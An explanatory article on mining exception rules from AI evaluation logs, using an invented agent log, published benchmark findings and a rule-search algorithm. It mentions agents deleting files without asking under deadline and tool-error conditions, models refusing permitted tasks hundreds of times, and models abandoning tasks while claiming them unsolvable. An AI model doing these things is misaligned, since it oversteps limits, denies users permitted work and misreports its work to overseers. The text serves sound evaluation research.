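# Mining exception rules from AI evaluation logs: finding where safe behaviour reverses, and ruling out chance

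## What an exception rule is, and why an average safety score hides it

An exception rule describes a rare combination of conditions under which a usually reliable pattern reverses. For example, wearing a seat belt is safe, but it can be risky for a small child. Researchers in data mining, the branch of computer science that searches large tables for useful patterns, began studying such rules in the 1990s and have since looked for them in records on subjects as varied as mushrooms and meningitis patients.

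Tests of AI systems produce similar tables. A developer tests whether a model behaves safely by giving it many tasks and recording the inputs, outputs, tool calls, settings and scores of each attempt, or run. These records form an evaluation log. The headline result is usually an average, such as safe behaviour in 97% of runs. That figure can be accurate even if the model fails almost every time two particular circumstances coincide. Exception mining means searching the log for those circumstances and then checking that the pattern is not due to chance.

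### Association rules

Rule mining starts with a table in which each row is a record and each column is a feature. In *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993) used shop sales, where each row was a customer's purchase and each column showed whether it included a certain item. They looked for statements such as "90% of purchases that include bread and butter also include milk." Such a statement, called an association rule, has a set of conditions (bread and butter), an outcome (milk), and a figure for how often the outcome accompanies the conditions. Unlike a rule of logic, it can hold despite a few counterexamples.

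Five shopping baskets, which Tan, Steinbach and Kumar (2004), in *Introduction to Data Mining*, use for teaching, are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Basket | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | bread, milk |
| 2 | bread, diapers, beer, eggs |
| 3 | milk, diapers, beer, cola |
| 4 | bread, milk, diapers, beer |
| 5 | bread, milk, diapers, cola |

The rule "milk and diapers, so beer" applies to baskets 3, 4 and 5, which contain milk and diapers. Two of those three also contain beer, so the rule's confidence, the share of rows meeting its conditions that also have its outcome, is 2/3, or 67%. (This is different from the confidence level of a statistical estimate.) The rule's support is the share of all rows that it covers, which authors count in two ways. Agrawal and colleagues count the rows that have both the conditions and the outcome, which gives 2 of 5, or 40%. Others count all rows that meet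 the conditions, which gives 3 of 5, or 60%. SMU's *A Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules* calls this second quantity "coverage".

A rule's confidence depends on its direction. In 46,873 transactions from a large retailer, Agrawal and colleagues found that 79.51% of those with auto accessories also included automotive services, while 71.60% of those with automotive services also included auto accessories. Support was 11.81% in both directions because it is the share of all transactions that included both.

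High confidence can also mislead. Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki (2010) give the example of 100 people, 90 of whom drink coffee. Of the 20 who drink tea, 15 also drink coffee, so the rule "tea, so coffee" has a confidence of 75%, even though tea drinkers are less likely than others to drink coffee. Lift corrects for this by dividing the rule's confidence by the outcome's share of all rows, which here gives 0.75 / 0.90, or 0.83. A lift of 1 means that the conditions and the outcome are unrelated, a lift above 1 that the outcome is more common when the conditions hold, and a lift below 1 that it is less common. The beer rule has a lift of 0.67 / 0.60, about 1.1, but this is almost meaningless with only five baskets, and lift doesn't account for the number of rows. *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules* (Hahsler and Hornik, 2008) compared simulated shopping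 data containing no associations with real grocery sales and found that lift filters out random noise poorly.

The usual way to guard against noise is to set a minimum support. Agrawal and colleagues kept only rules with a support of at least 1% and a confidence of at least 50%, partly for statistical reasons and partly because a shop has little use for patterns that few customers follow. But a minimum support also removes rare combinations before anyone has looked at them. Kong, Jong and Ryang (2016) object in *Rare Association Rule Mining for Network Intrusion Detection* that rare events are the ones that matter in their field, since most network traffic is innocent. Similarly, if a model is safe 97% of the time, a minimum support can remove the rare combinations in which it is unsafe.

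### The three-part pattern

Lowering the floor lets in many rare rules, most of them worthless, so a search needs another way to choose among them. From 1996 onwards, the computer scientist Einoshin Suzuki proposed looking for a rare rule that contradicts a common one and reporting the two together. Suzuki and Kodratoff's *Discovery of Surprising Exception Rules Based on Intensity of Implication* describes the seat-belt case, in which the common rule is that using a seat belt is safe, but car accident data produced the unexpected rule that a belt is risky for a small child.

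A strong rule describes the common pattern, such as "wears a belt, so safe". Older papers also call it a common sense rule, though Suzuki and Żytkow concede in *Unified Algorithm for Undirected Discovery of Exception Rules* (2000) that a rule that a program finds unaided may contain little common sense. An exception rule adds a condition to the strong rule and has the opposite outcome, as in "wears a belt and is a small child, so at risk".

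The remaining part, the reference rule, takes the added condition by itself ("is a small child, so at risk") and has to be weak. If small children came to harm in most of the recorded accidents, belted or not, the exception would follow from what everyone already knew about children and would reveal nothing about belts. *Data Mining Methods for Discovering Interesting Exceptions from an Unsupervised Table* (Suzuki, 2006) gives an example in which jobless people rarely get credit cards, but those with large assets do get them. This reversal is hardly surprising, presumably because people with large assets get credit cards whatever their employment.

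Suzuki and Kodratoff searched a standard table of 8,124 mushrooms and estimated, at the 90% confidence level, that at least 86.6% of those with narrow gills are poisonous. Yet all 72 of the narrow-gilled mushrooms that also had an enlarging stalk and grew singly were edible. The stalk and solitary growth do not explain this on their own, because at most 28.0% of all the mushrooms with those two features are edible.

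The method's inventors came to accept less evidence for an exception. Antibiotics cure infections, but some weakened hospital patients died after taking them, because the drugs killed the bacteria that competed with MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus. In Suzuki's slides for Kyushu University (2014), antibiotics lead to a cure, antibiotics with staphylococci lead to death, and staphylococci alone do not lead to death. When doctors in the United States first noticed the pattern, they had only a handful of cases. Suzuki and Kodratoff point out that Suzuki's previous program, which required reliable rules, would not easily have found it, since a huge number of other rules had more cases behind them. They therefore loosened the requirements for the exception, accepting that the search would tolerate noise less well. Mining a safety log involves the same trade-off, because the exceptions most worth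 knowing early have the least evidence.

An exception rule is also different from a single odd record. Statisticians call such a record an outlier, and Suzuki cites D. M. Hawkins's 1980 definition of it as an observation so far from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. An exception rule describes a set of conditions, so it can be used to predict the next row that meets them. If an agent wipes a database in one run out of thousands, the developer has an incident to investigate, but if it does so whenever two named conditions hold, the developer can recreate those conditions and see whether it happens again. Suzuki and Żytkow remark that machine learning researchers for a long time ignored small deviant groups or took them for noise. Some of these groups are noise, so a search for exceptions needs statistics as well as a good definition.

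### An invented log

The log in this example is invented. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a file system or an email program, attempts 2,000 tasks five times each. The log has one row for each of the 10,000 runs, and its columns record conditions such as whether the task states a deadline or whether a tool returns an error. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, labels each run safe or unsafe. "Unsafe" here means only that the agent takes an irreversible action, such as deleting files, without asking first. The judge labels 300 runs, or 3%, unsafe.

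When the task states a deadline, 80 of 2,000 runs are unsafe (4%). When a tool returns an error, 50 of 1,000 runs are unsafe (5%). Both rates are only slightly above average. But when a deadline and a tool error occur together, 34 of 40 runs are unsafe (85%). Those 40 runs come from eight tasks. We call this pattern exception A.

| Conditions | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
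| Deadline and tool error | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Deadline, no tool error | 1,960 | 46 | 2.3% |
| Tool error, no deadline | 960 | 16 | 1.7% |
| Neither | 7,040 | 204 | 2.9% |
| All runs | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% |

In Suzuki's terms, the strong rule is "if the task states a deadline, the behaviour is safe", with a confidence of 96%. The exception rule is "if the task states a deadline and a tool returns an error, the behaviour is unsafe", with a confidence of 85%. The reference rule, "if a tool returns an error, the behaviour is unsafe", has a confidence of only 5%, so tool errors alone do not predict the failure. Suzuki and Żytkow compute support from a rule's conditions alone, without its outcome. By that measure, the strong rule has a support of 20% and the exception rule 0.4%, so the 1% minimum used for shop data would have excluded the exception rule.

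The strong rule has high confidence because nearly all runs are safe. Its lift is 0.96 / 0.97, or 0.99, so a deadline does not make the agent safer. The rule is used only to set the expectation that the exception contradicts. The exception has a lift of 0.85 / 0.03, or about 28.

The table also shows why looking at one condition at a time fails. The 40 runs with both a deadline and a tool error account for all of the apparent excess in the 4% and 5% unsafe rates. Without those runs, the unsafe rate is 2.3% with deadlines and 1.7% with tool errors, both below the average. An analyst who compared runs with and without deadlines, and then runs with and without tool errors, would find two mild effects. They might reasonably recommend making the agent a little more careful about each, and miss that the fault occurs when the two coincide.

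### What the average leaves out

If the developer repaired the fault completely, all 34 failures in A would become safe runs. The number of unsafe runs would fall from 300 to 266, and the overall unsafe rate from 3% to about 2.7%. Dropping the 40 runs from the log would give nearly the same rate (266 of 9,960). Similarly, if a new version of the model acquired such a fault, its overall safety score would fall by about a third of a percentage point, which a reader could easily attribute to ordinary variation between test rounds.

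An average safety score hides a small exception because the overall failure rate is the sum of each group's failure rate multiplied by its share of the runs, so a small group has little effect on it. Exception A covers 0.4% of the runs and has an 85% failure rate, so it adds 0.004 × 0.85, or 0.34 percentage points, to the overall rate. It would add only 0.4 points if the agent failed every time.

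That 0.4% share depends on the choices of whoever wrote the tasks, and it may differ from the share in real use. A company whose staff work to deadlines on unreliable software might meet the combination in 10% of runs. If the unsafe rates with and without the combination stayed the same, the company's overall unsafe rate would be about 11%. The test average would be a poor guide for that company, even though its numbers were correct.

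The average is still useful. Of the 300 unsafe runs, 266 lie outside A, so a developer who wants to reduce total failures on these tasks has more to gain there. But the failures in A are concentrated, so someone can foresee them, avoid them, or cause them on purpose.

### Two smaller finds, and the question of chance

The same search finds two more exceptions. Exception B covers three runs, each from a different task, and Exception C covers five runs, all from one task. Every run in both is unsafe, though both exceptions lie inside strong rules with an unsafe rate of 3%. B and C score higher than A on confidence (100% against 85%) and on lift (about 33 against 28). Few people would trust three runs more than forty, so these measures are missing something.

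The missing element is how easily chance could have produced the same counts. To measure this, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, an assumption that nothing special is going on. For exception B, the null hypothesis is that the added condition makes no difference, so each of the three runs had the same 3% chance of being unsafe as the other runs under the strong rule. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one in the log if the null hypothesis is true. No result could be more extreme than three unsafe runs out of three, so if the runs are independent, the p-value for B is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03, or 27 in a million.

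A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the finding is a fluke, though many people read it that way. A spurious exception is one that appears in the log but would not hold in further runs, and working out how likely B is to be spurious also requires knowing how common real exceptions are. The p-value calculation also assumes that B was chosen in advance, but a search picked it from a great many candidate rules because it looked extreme.

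For exception C, the same multiplication gives 0.03 to the fifth power, about 24 in a billion, but this much smaller probability isn't stronger evidence, because all five runs share a task. If that task's instructions happen to read like permission to delete the files, the agent may well delete them on every attempt, and the log then records one observation five times. People reading the log can notice this only if each row also records which task the run came from.

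## Turning an evaluation log into a table that can be searched

A rule search needs a table, but an evaluation log is mostly text. Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's instructions, its messages, the tools it called and what those tools returned, which can fill dozens of pages. The choices made in turning this text into rows and columns can create a false exception or hide a real one.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps in order: define the purpose, organise the logs in a database, read some of them, narrow the question to something measurable, build a scanner, check the scanner, and use the results. A scanner is any automated method of labelling transcripts, from a search for fixed phrases to a language model with written instructions. An automated judge is therefore a scanner for unsafe behaviour. The steps suit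 any log analysis, but exception mining needs more care than most because it looks for small groups that differ sharply from the rest, and faulty tests and labels also produce such groups.

### What a log contains

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 6,390 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests, in which nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. In every task, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text on a test computer and submit it. The newest models solved 55% of the tasks at least once, but that figure doesn't explain the failures. In about 30% of one model's transcripts, which were roughly 800 messages long, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", typically typed into the tool for submitting answers. These runs were scored as failures to solve the task, even though the model had never tried to solve it.

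Other oddities came partly from the test setup. Another model had a usage-policy flag, a warning from its developer, in 31% of its transcripts. Whenever a model wrote a message without calling a tool, the test software sent it a prompt to continue. These prompts cluttered the transcripts of three models that called tools in fewer than 75% of their messages. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high". A search of this log could easily find a rule linking one model to failure on certain tasks when the cause is a developer's filter or a setting that had no effect.

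Faulty tasks are harder to spot. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents act as an airline's customer service staff. Nine tasks had an expected answer that conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When those tasks were removed, the average share of tasks that agents passed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A task with a wrong answer key tends to fail on every attempt, much like the single task behind exception C in the invented log.

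A fault can also change what the model does. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent behaviour whose error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test. An analyst who found a reversal after tool errors in such a log might wrongly attribute it to the errors themselves rather than to the path in their messages. This is a good reason to read transcripts before building columns, and to read some again when a search finds a rule.

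### One row for each run

The invented log has one row for each run. A row for each message would give more data, and AISI found that its scanner labelled single messages more reliably than whole transcripts. But a run with 800 refusals still counts as one refused run, so message labels need combining before the search. By default, Inspect Scout, the open-source program that Dubois and colleagues use, creates one row for each result a scanner returns, so three findings in one transcript produce three rows. The analyst can ask for one row per transcript instead, according to *Workflow*, a page of Meridian Labs' documentation for the program.

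The same page lists the columns that come with each transcript, including the task's identifier, the number of the repeat, the model and its settings, the score, the message count, and any error or limit that ended the run. Exception mining requires the task identifier because repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence. Tasks that are rewordings of each other raise a similar problem, so the table also needs a column for task family. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested 5,694 prompts and trained a program to predict failures. They excluded from its training data any prompt with the same intent as those it would score.

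Leaving out incomplete runs can distort the unsafe rate. Dubois and colleagues removed them from their example, which is common practice. Suppose 200 runs of a test combine a deadline with a tool error. In 160 of them, the agent stops to ask for permission, nobody answers, and the run hits its time limit. In 34 the agent deletes files, and in the other six it finishes safely. The unsafe rate is 34 of 200, or 17%. Removing the unfinished runs raises it to 34 of 40, or 85%, because those were the runs in which the agent behaved best. The invented log still has all 10,000 rows, so exception A did not arise this way, but in a real log it would be worth counting the missing runs in each group before trusting the rate.

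### Choosing the outcome

The outcome column has to record whether the model's behaviour was safe, given the request. Refusal and compliance are fairly easy to label, but many safety tests include harmless requests to see whether the model is overcautious, and complying with those is usually correct. If the column records compliance instead of safety, a search might report that the model complies with questions about chemistry, except when they ask how to make a nerve agent. That has the form of an exception rule, but the model is doing exactly what its developer wants in both cases.

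*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI institutes in which the judge and the human annotators marked each answer separately for whether it was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Some prompts were benign, and some unacceptable answers opened with a warning but then gave harmful instructions. A refusal column can still be useful in a search for overcaution, where the outcome is unnecessary refusal of harmless requests.

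The analyst must also decide how to label runs that cannot usefully be called safe or unsafe. An agent that crashes in its first minute deletes nothing, so it counts as safe under a simple definition. Broadwater and Broadwater counted gibberish and generation errors as non-failures, whereas Vij and colleagues introduced a "not applicable" label for edge cases. A separate label seems better for exception mining. Without one, a condition that makes the agent break down will look like one that makes it safe, and the strong rules that the search relies on will partly reflect breakdowns rather than safe behaviour.

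### Conditions that come before the outcome

A condition is useful only if it could have helped cause the outcome, so it has to be settled before the outcome occurs. "The transcript is short" fails this requirement. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request in one sentence leaves a short transcript, so a search would find that short transcripts are safe simply because refusals are safe. Refusals can also produce long transcripts. In AISI's tests, most transcripts under 100 messages were successful solves, while one model's refusals ran to about 800 messages because it kept submitting them as answers.

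| Possible condition | When it is settled | Suitable for the search? |
|---|---|---|
| The task states a deadline | Before the run | Yes |
| Language, model version, available tools | Before the run | Yes |
| Tool error that the test designer built into the task | Before the run | Yes |
| Tool error caused by the agent's own command | During the run | Only if it clearly came before the unsafe act |
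| Number of messages, total time, tokens used | At the end of the run | No |

If a column records any tool error in the run, the analyst could mistake a result of a deletion for its cause, because an agent that has deleted a folder will get an error when it next tries to open a file there. In the invented log, the test designer builds the errors into the tasks, so the same error occurs in all five runs of a task before the agent can delete anything. Where errors occur by accident, the analyst has to check in the transcripts whether the error came before the deletion.

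Something the agent writes partway through a run, such as a remark that time is running out, comes before the deletion and could help a monitoring program stop the agent. But the remark is part of the behaviour that needs explaining, and a developer can't set it directly in a new test as they can a deadline.

### Hidden choices in the labels

Some conditions, such as the model version, are already in the log. Analysts have to extract others from the text, and searching for fixed phrases is an unreliable way to do it. Dubois and colleagues ran agents on 40 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each, and saw unexpectedly low scores. After reading some transcripts, they suspected refusals and searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few cases, but models worded their refusals in varied ways, especially across model generations, and some clear refusals contained none of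 the obvious words. A column built this way could make one model version appear to refuse less than another merely because it words its refusals differently.

The same weakness affects conditions. A search for the word "deadline" misses a task that says "I need this before my three o'clock call". It may also match tasks that mention a deadline for something else, which dilutes a real exception. If 40 ordinary runs with a tool error but no deadline were wrongly added to exception A's group, about 35 of its 80 runs would be unsafe, and its unsafe rate would fall from 85% to about 43%.

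Dubois and colleagues therefore switched to a language model with written definitions of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal (never attempting it). They advise giving the scanner examples of each category and asking it to explain its answer before choosing a label. They also advise making it cite the relevant messages, since scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. The whole setup needs checking again whenever the scanner's underlying model changes.

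When numeric values such as deadlines are grouped into bins, it is safer to set the boundaries from the values alone, before looking at which runs were unsafe. Suppose five runs have deadlines of 11, 12, 14, 17 and 18 minutes, and the middle three are unsafe. A bin of 10 to 20 minutes contains three unsafe runs out of five, or 60%, while a bin of 12 to 17 minutes contains three out of three. An analyst who chooses the second bin after seeing the outcomes has turned unremarkable data into an exception in which every run is unsafe. A number with only ten different values can be cut into 55 ranges of neighbouring values, and the final table shows only the one the analyst kept.

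Having a language model read the failures and suggest what they have in common has the same effect on a larger scale. The model might read all 34 failures in exception A and propose "the instruction sounds impatient", chosen from hundreds of possible descriptions because it fits these runs. Such suggestions are a good source of ideas. Dubois and colleagues recommend using language models to explore logs, but warn that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence. To use a suggested label in a search, the analyst can write down its definition, have a scanner apply it to the task instructions with the outcomes hidden, and test it on tasks that were not used to suggest it. Labels that someone tried and dropped still count as part of the search, and later tests have to allow for them.

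*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these choices can affect conclusions drawn from social science data. The study used 18 language models to label texts for 37 tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by producing a false one. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, someone determined to find a statistically significant one could do so by choosing the right combination of model and prompt wording. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the labelling setup in advance and reporting every combination tried. Nobody has measured how far these figures apply to safety logs, though the mechanism is the same.

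### How a judge's mistakes become exceptions

Another problem with the outcome column is that a judge's mistakes can form a pattern. Suppose 1% of runs in every language are truly unsafe and the judge catches all of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of safe runs in most languages, but 30% in one language that it reads badly.

| | Most languages | The badly read language |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 1% | 1% |
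| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 2% | 30% |
| Runs labelled unsafe | 1% + (2% × 99%) = 3.0% | 1% + (30% × 99%) = 30.7% |

The model behaves the same in every language, but its unsafe rate in the log is ten times as high in one of them. Even in the other languages, two-thirds of the runs labelled unsafe are actually safe. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that when violations are rare, false alarms distort the measured rate much more than missed cases do.

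An unsafe rate of 31% is a striking difference, but it isn't yet a reversal, because most runs in that language are still labelled safe. It can easily become one if the judge's false alarms are concentrated in one kind of run. Suppose they occur only in runs that quote computer commands, which make up a third of the runs in that language, and that the judge wrongly flags 90% of the safe ones. The average false alarm rate is still 30%. The strong rule "quotes a command, so safe" holds in general, but runs that quote a command in this language are labelled unsafe about 90% of the time. The reference rule, from the language alone to unsafe behaviour, has a confidence of only about 31%. Together these results form an exception rule, even though the model has done nothing unusual.

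An automatic scorer that is accurate overall may still exaggerate the difference between two prompts. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist and recorded whether they made unsupported claims. The automatic scorer had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases, where 1 is perfect) of 0.916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. Crayton also compared a neutral follow-up with one that expressed certainty about the model's knowledge. The scorer's labels showed a rate of unsupported claims 9.3 percentage points higher after the second follow-up, while those of a separate language model, used as the reference, showed an increase of only 2.3 points on the same cases, with an interval that included zero. The differences in false alarm rate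 between prompts were not statistically significant, with only 48 responses per prompt, and the reference model's labels may also be wrong.

Model version can act in the same way as language. An unchanged judge can still make different mistakes on each new version, because each version writes differently. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports that one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two customer service agents by penalising a procedural habit that had no bearing on the correct result. A log that covers several versions could therefore contain an apparent exception for the newest one that comes only from how the judge scores its style.

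Harmful answers that the judge misses tend to hide exceptions. In the joint test by the government institutes, the judge and humans disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common reason was that the judge accepted a harmful answer because it began with a warning. If some combination of conditions makes a model give more harmful answers and also more warnings, this error will hide the group that the search is meant to find.

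### Checking the judge

The usual check is to have people label a sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare their labels with those verdicts. Broadwater and Broadwater did this for 200 responses, which one of them labelled. The published figures imply the following counts.

| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 73 | 17 |
| Judge: safe | 23 | 87 |

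The judge and the human agreed on 160 of the 200 responses, or 80.0%. If each had labelled at random but chosen "unsafe" just as often, they would have agreed about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far their agreement was from chance towards perfect agreement as a fraction, was 0.598. Precision, the share of flagged responses that were unsafe, was 81.1% (73 of 90). Recall, the share of unsafe responses that the judge flagged, was 76.0% (73 of 96).

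The most worrying number for exception mining, which these measures leave out, is that the judge flagged 17 of the 104 safe responses, or 16%. The false alarm rate across the whole experiment can't be that high, because the judge flagged only about 7.5% of all responses from one model and 0.63% from the other. It flagged 45% of the sample, so flagged responses must make up a far larger share of the sample than of the log. A check like this can give a fair idea of precision if its flagged responses are typical, but its recall and false alarm rate don't describe the log. A search for exceptions also needs a separate check for each category of prompt, and Broadwater and Broadwater note that most categories had too few examples for a reliable one.

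If the judge's error rates are known, there is a simple correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives in a slightly different form:

true unsafe rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

For the badly read language, this gives (30.7% − 30%) / (100% − 30%), or 1%, which is correct. With the 2% false alarm rate from the other languages, it gives about 29%, so the false exception barely shrinks. The correction is also fragile. Estimating the false alarm rate in that language at 25% instead of 30% would give 7.6%. Crayton tried a similar correction with a separate error rate for each prompt and got a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Reusing an old model version's error rates for a new version is also unsafe. When Li did this for coding agents, the error in the comparison grew from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

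It's usually easier to read the runs. In the example with the badly read language, only about 3% of the flagged runs are truly unsafe, so someone who read 20 of them would expect to find at most one and could reject the false exception in an afternoon. For exception A, a person can read all 40 runs, including the six that the judge called safe. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that for rare events such as database deletion, the scanner should miss as few cases as possible, since people can easily check the few flagged ones by hand. Whoever reads the flagged runs should also read some runs labelled safe in comparable groups, in case the judge overlooks the same behaviour there.

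The definition needs checking as well as the judge. The refusal scanner that Dubois and colleagues built had an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples, but while reviewing those results they noticed that some models abandoned the task and claimed it was unsolvable. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this and compared the scanner with the same human labels again. The change was sensible, but samples that helped shape a definition can no longer test it independently. Kirgis and colleagues advise setting aside some labelled runs until the definition is final. In a search for exceptions, those runs should come from tasks that weren't used to revise the definition, because another run of the same task may contain the wording that led to the change.

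## Searching for rare conditions that reverse a strong rule

Once the log is a table, a program can search it for exceptions, but it needs an exact definition of an exception. Suzuki's definition compares five quantities with thresholds that the analyst chooses. Checking every combination of conditions would take too long on a large table, so a practical program also needs a way to skip most of them.

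### The five thresholds

Let Y stand for the conditions of the strong rule, Z for the conditions that the exception adds, x for the usual outcome and x′ for its opposite. Y and Z can each be one condition or several that must hold together. The rules are then:

- strong rule: Y → x
- exception rule: Y and Z → x′
- reference rule: Z → x′

For exception A in the invented log, Y is "the task states a deadline", Z is "a tool returns an error", x is "safe" and x′ is "unsafe".

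Suzuki sets minimum support and confidence for the strong rule, separate minimums for the exception, and a maximum confidence for the reference rule. Support here measures how often a rule's conditions hold, whether or not its conclusion does. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Quantity | Threshold | Exception A |
|---|---|---|
| Support of the strong rule | at least 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Confidence of the strong rule | at least 0.95 | 0.96 |
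| Support of the exception | at least 0.0003 (3 runs) | 0.004 (40 runs) |
| Confidence of the exception | at least 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Confidence of the reference rule | at most 0.50 | 0.05 |

Exception A meets every criterion. The minimum support for an exception is very low because the search also has to find exception B, which covers only three runs.

The minimum thresholds for the strong rule ensure there is a reliable pattern to reverse. Suzuki describes another program, DIG, which looks for conditions that matter only in combination. In the mushroom data, it found that 50% of mushrooms with brown or red caps are edible, as are 51% of those with a bulbous stalk root, but 100% of those with both. The two features interact, as the deadline and the tool error do in A, but there is no strong rule to reverse because neither feature alone predicts whether a mushroom is edible.

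The ceiling on the reference rule can make the search discard an exception because of the exception's own runs. Those runs meet both Y and Z, so they also count towards the reference rule and raise its confidence. This hardly matters in the invented log, because only 40 of the 1,000 runs with a tool error belong to A. But suppose the test designer had built tool errors into just ten tasks, eight of them with deadlines. At least 34 of the 50 runs with a tool error (68%) would then be unsafe, and the search would discard A. That would be reasonable, since ten runs without a deadline are too few to show whether tool errors cause the failure by themselves. The developer would need more tasks with a tool error and no deadline.

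Suzuki's 2006 version of the definition also requires the strong rule's confidence to be at least as high as the usual outcome's share of the whole table, and the reference rule's confidence to be no higher than the opposite outcome's share. This causes problems in a safety log. In the invented log, 97% of runs are safe and 3% are unsafe. Exception A fails both requirements because only 96% of runs with a deadline are safe and 5% of runs with a tool error are unsafe.

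The 40 runs in A cause both failures, because without them the unsafe rate is below average for both conditions. When nearly all runs are safe, it therefore seems better to calculate these comparisons without the exception's own runs, or to use only fixed thresholds, as Suzuki and Kodratoff did in 1998.

### Why one support floor is not enough

A support floor of 1% excludes exception A, but lowering the floor for every rule admits a very large number of other rules, because common conditions combine in many ways. A table with 60 possible conditions has 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin, in *Unexpectedness as a Measure of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, cite a search by Stanford researchers that produced more than 20,000 rules from about 30,000 census records. The researchers remarked that the rules at the top of the list were obvious.

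A single floor also conflicts with the definition of an exception, because most runs in an exception are counterexamples to the strong rule. If at least 95% of the strong rule's runs are safe, at most 5% can be unsafe. If at least 80% of the exception's runs are unsafe, the exception can cover at most 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%, of the strong rule's runs. For the 2,000 runs with a deadline, that is 125 runs. A floor of 1%, or 100 runs, would allow only exceptions of 100 to 125 runs. If a strong rule covers 1,000 runs, an exception to it can cover at most 62, so the search could never find one.

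Suzuki and Kodratoff set separate minimums for how many records a strong rule and an exception must cover. In their mushroom search, a strong rule had to cover at least 20% of the 8,124 records, while an exception needed only 40, or about 0.5%. The program finds the strong rules first, then searches for rare groups only within the records those rules cover, so it considers only rare groups that contradict a strong rule.

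The confidence floor is less useful for a safety log than for the mushroom table. About half of the mushrooms in the table are edible, so a feature has to be informative to predict edibility or poison reliably. In a log where 97% of runs are safe, almost any common condition gives a strong rule, so the confidence floor excludes few rules. The support floor still limits the number of these rules, but most of the selection has to come from the requirements on the exception and the reference rule.

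The exception's floor is safer set as a number of runs than as a percentage. *A Bayesian Approach to Rule Mining* (Lopera González, Derungs and Amft, 2019) gives the example of a supermarket whose December receipts show which ingredients people buy together for holiday meals. In a full year of receipts, the same purchases fall below a percentage floor. Similarly, if a developer added 10,000 runs without deadlines to the invented log, A's support would halve to 0.2%.

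Lopera González and colleagues propose replacing the support floor with a criterion based on Bayes' theorem. By default, the criterion accepts a rule only if its conditions hold in at least half of the rows that have the outcome, so it would miss A, which accounts for 34 of the 300 unsafe runs (11%). In general, it tends to reject a rare cause of a failure that also has more common causes.

The floor can also apply to tasks instead of runs, or to both. A comes from eight tasks, B from three and C from one, so a floor of two tasks would remove only C. A floor of 40 runs would remove both B and C. Low floors are useful for early warnings, but they let in more candidate rules, and each extra rule makes the later statistical tests harder to pass.

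### The search, step by step

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Suzuki and Żytkow describe a general search for three-part patterns, with up to M conditions in each part, and estimate that its running time grows with the number of columns to the power 3M. Doubling the columns would make the search take about 8 times as long with one condition per part, and about 64 times as long with up to two.

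Adding a condition never raises a rule's support, because it can only remove runs from the group. If only 30 runs meet a certain pair of conditions and the minimum support is 40, the program can skip, or prune, every longer combination that contains the pair.

Adding a condition to a group also can't raise its number of safe runs, unsafe runs or different tasks, but it can raise confidence. Only 4% of the runs with a deadline are unsafe, compared with 85% of those that also have a tool error. A program that abandoned the deadline group because of its low percentage of unsafe runs would never reach exception A. Pruning must therefore use counts, not confidence.

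The steps below simplify Suzuki and Kodratoff's depth-first search, in which the program extends one combination as far as it can before it tries the next. The figures in brackets come from applying the thresholds in the table above to the invented log.

1. Number all the conditions. For each one, store the list of runs that meet it, and store a separate list of the unsafe runs.
2. Take one condition as Y and count its runs. If there are fewer than the strong rule's floor (1,000), abandon this Y and everything that extends it.
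3. Count the safe runs in Y. If there are fewer than the floor multiplied by the minimum confidence (1,000 × 0.95 = 950), abandon Y in the same way.
4. Calculate the share of Y's runs that are safe. If it is high enough (95%), Y gives a strong rule, so continue to step 5. If not, go to step 8.
5. Take a condition that is not in Y as Z, and keep only the runs that meet both. If there are fewer than the exception's floor (3), or too few of them are unsafe (3 × 0.80 = 2.4, so at least 3), abandon this Z and everything that extends it.
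6. If enough of the remaining runs are unsafe (80%), return to the full table and calculate the unsafe rate among all runs that meet Z. If it is no higher than the ceiling (50%), report the strong rule, the exception and the reference rule together.
7. Add to Z a condition with a higher number than any already in it, and repeat steps 5 and 6 until Y and Z together reach the maximum length (for example, three conditions). Then try the next Z.
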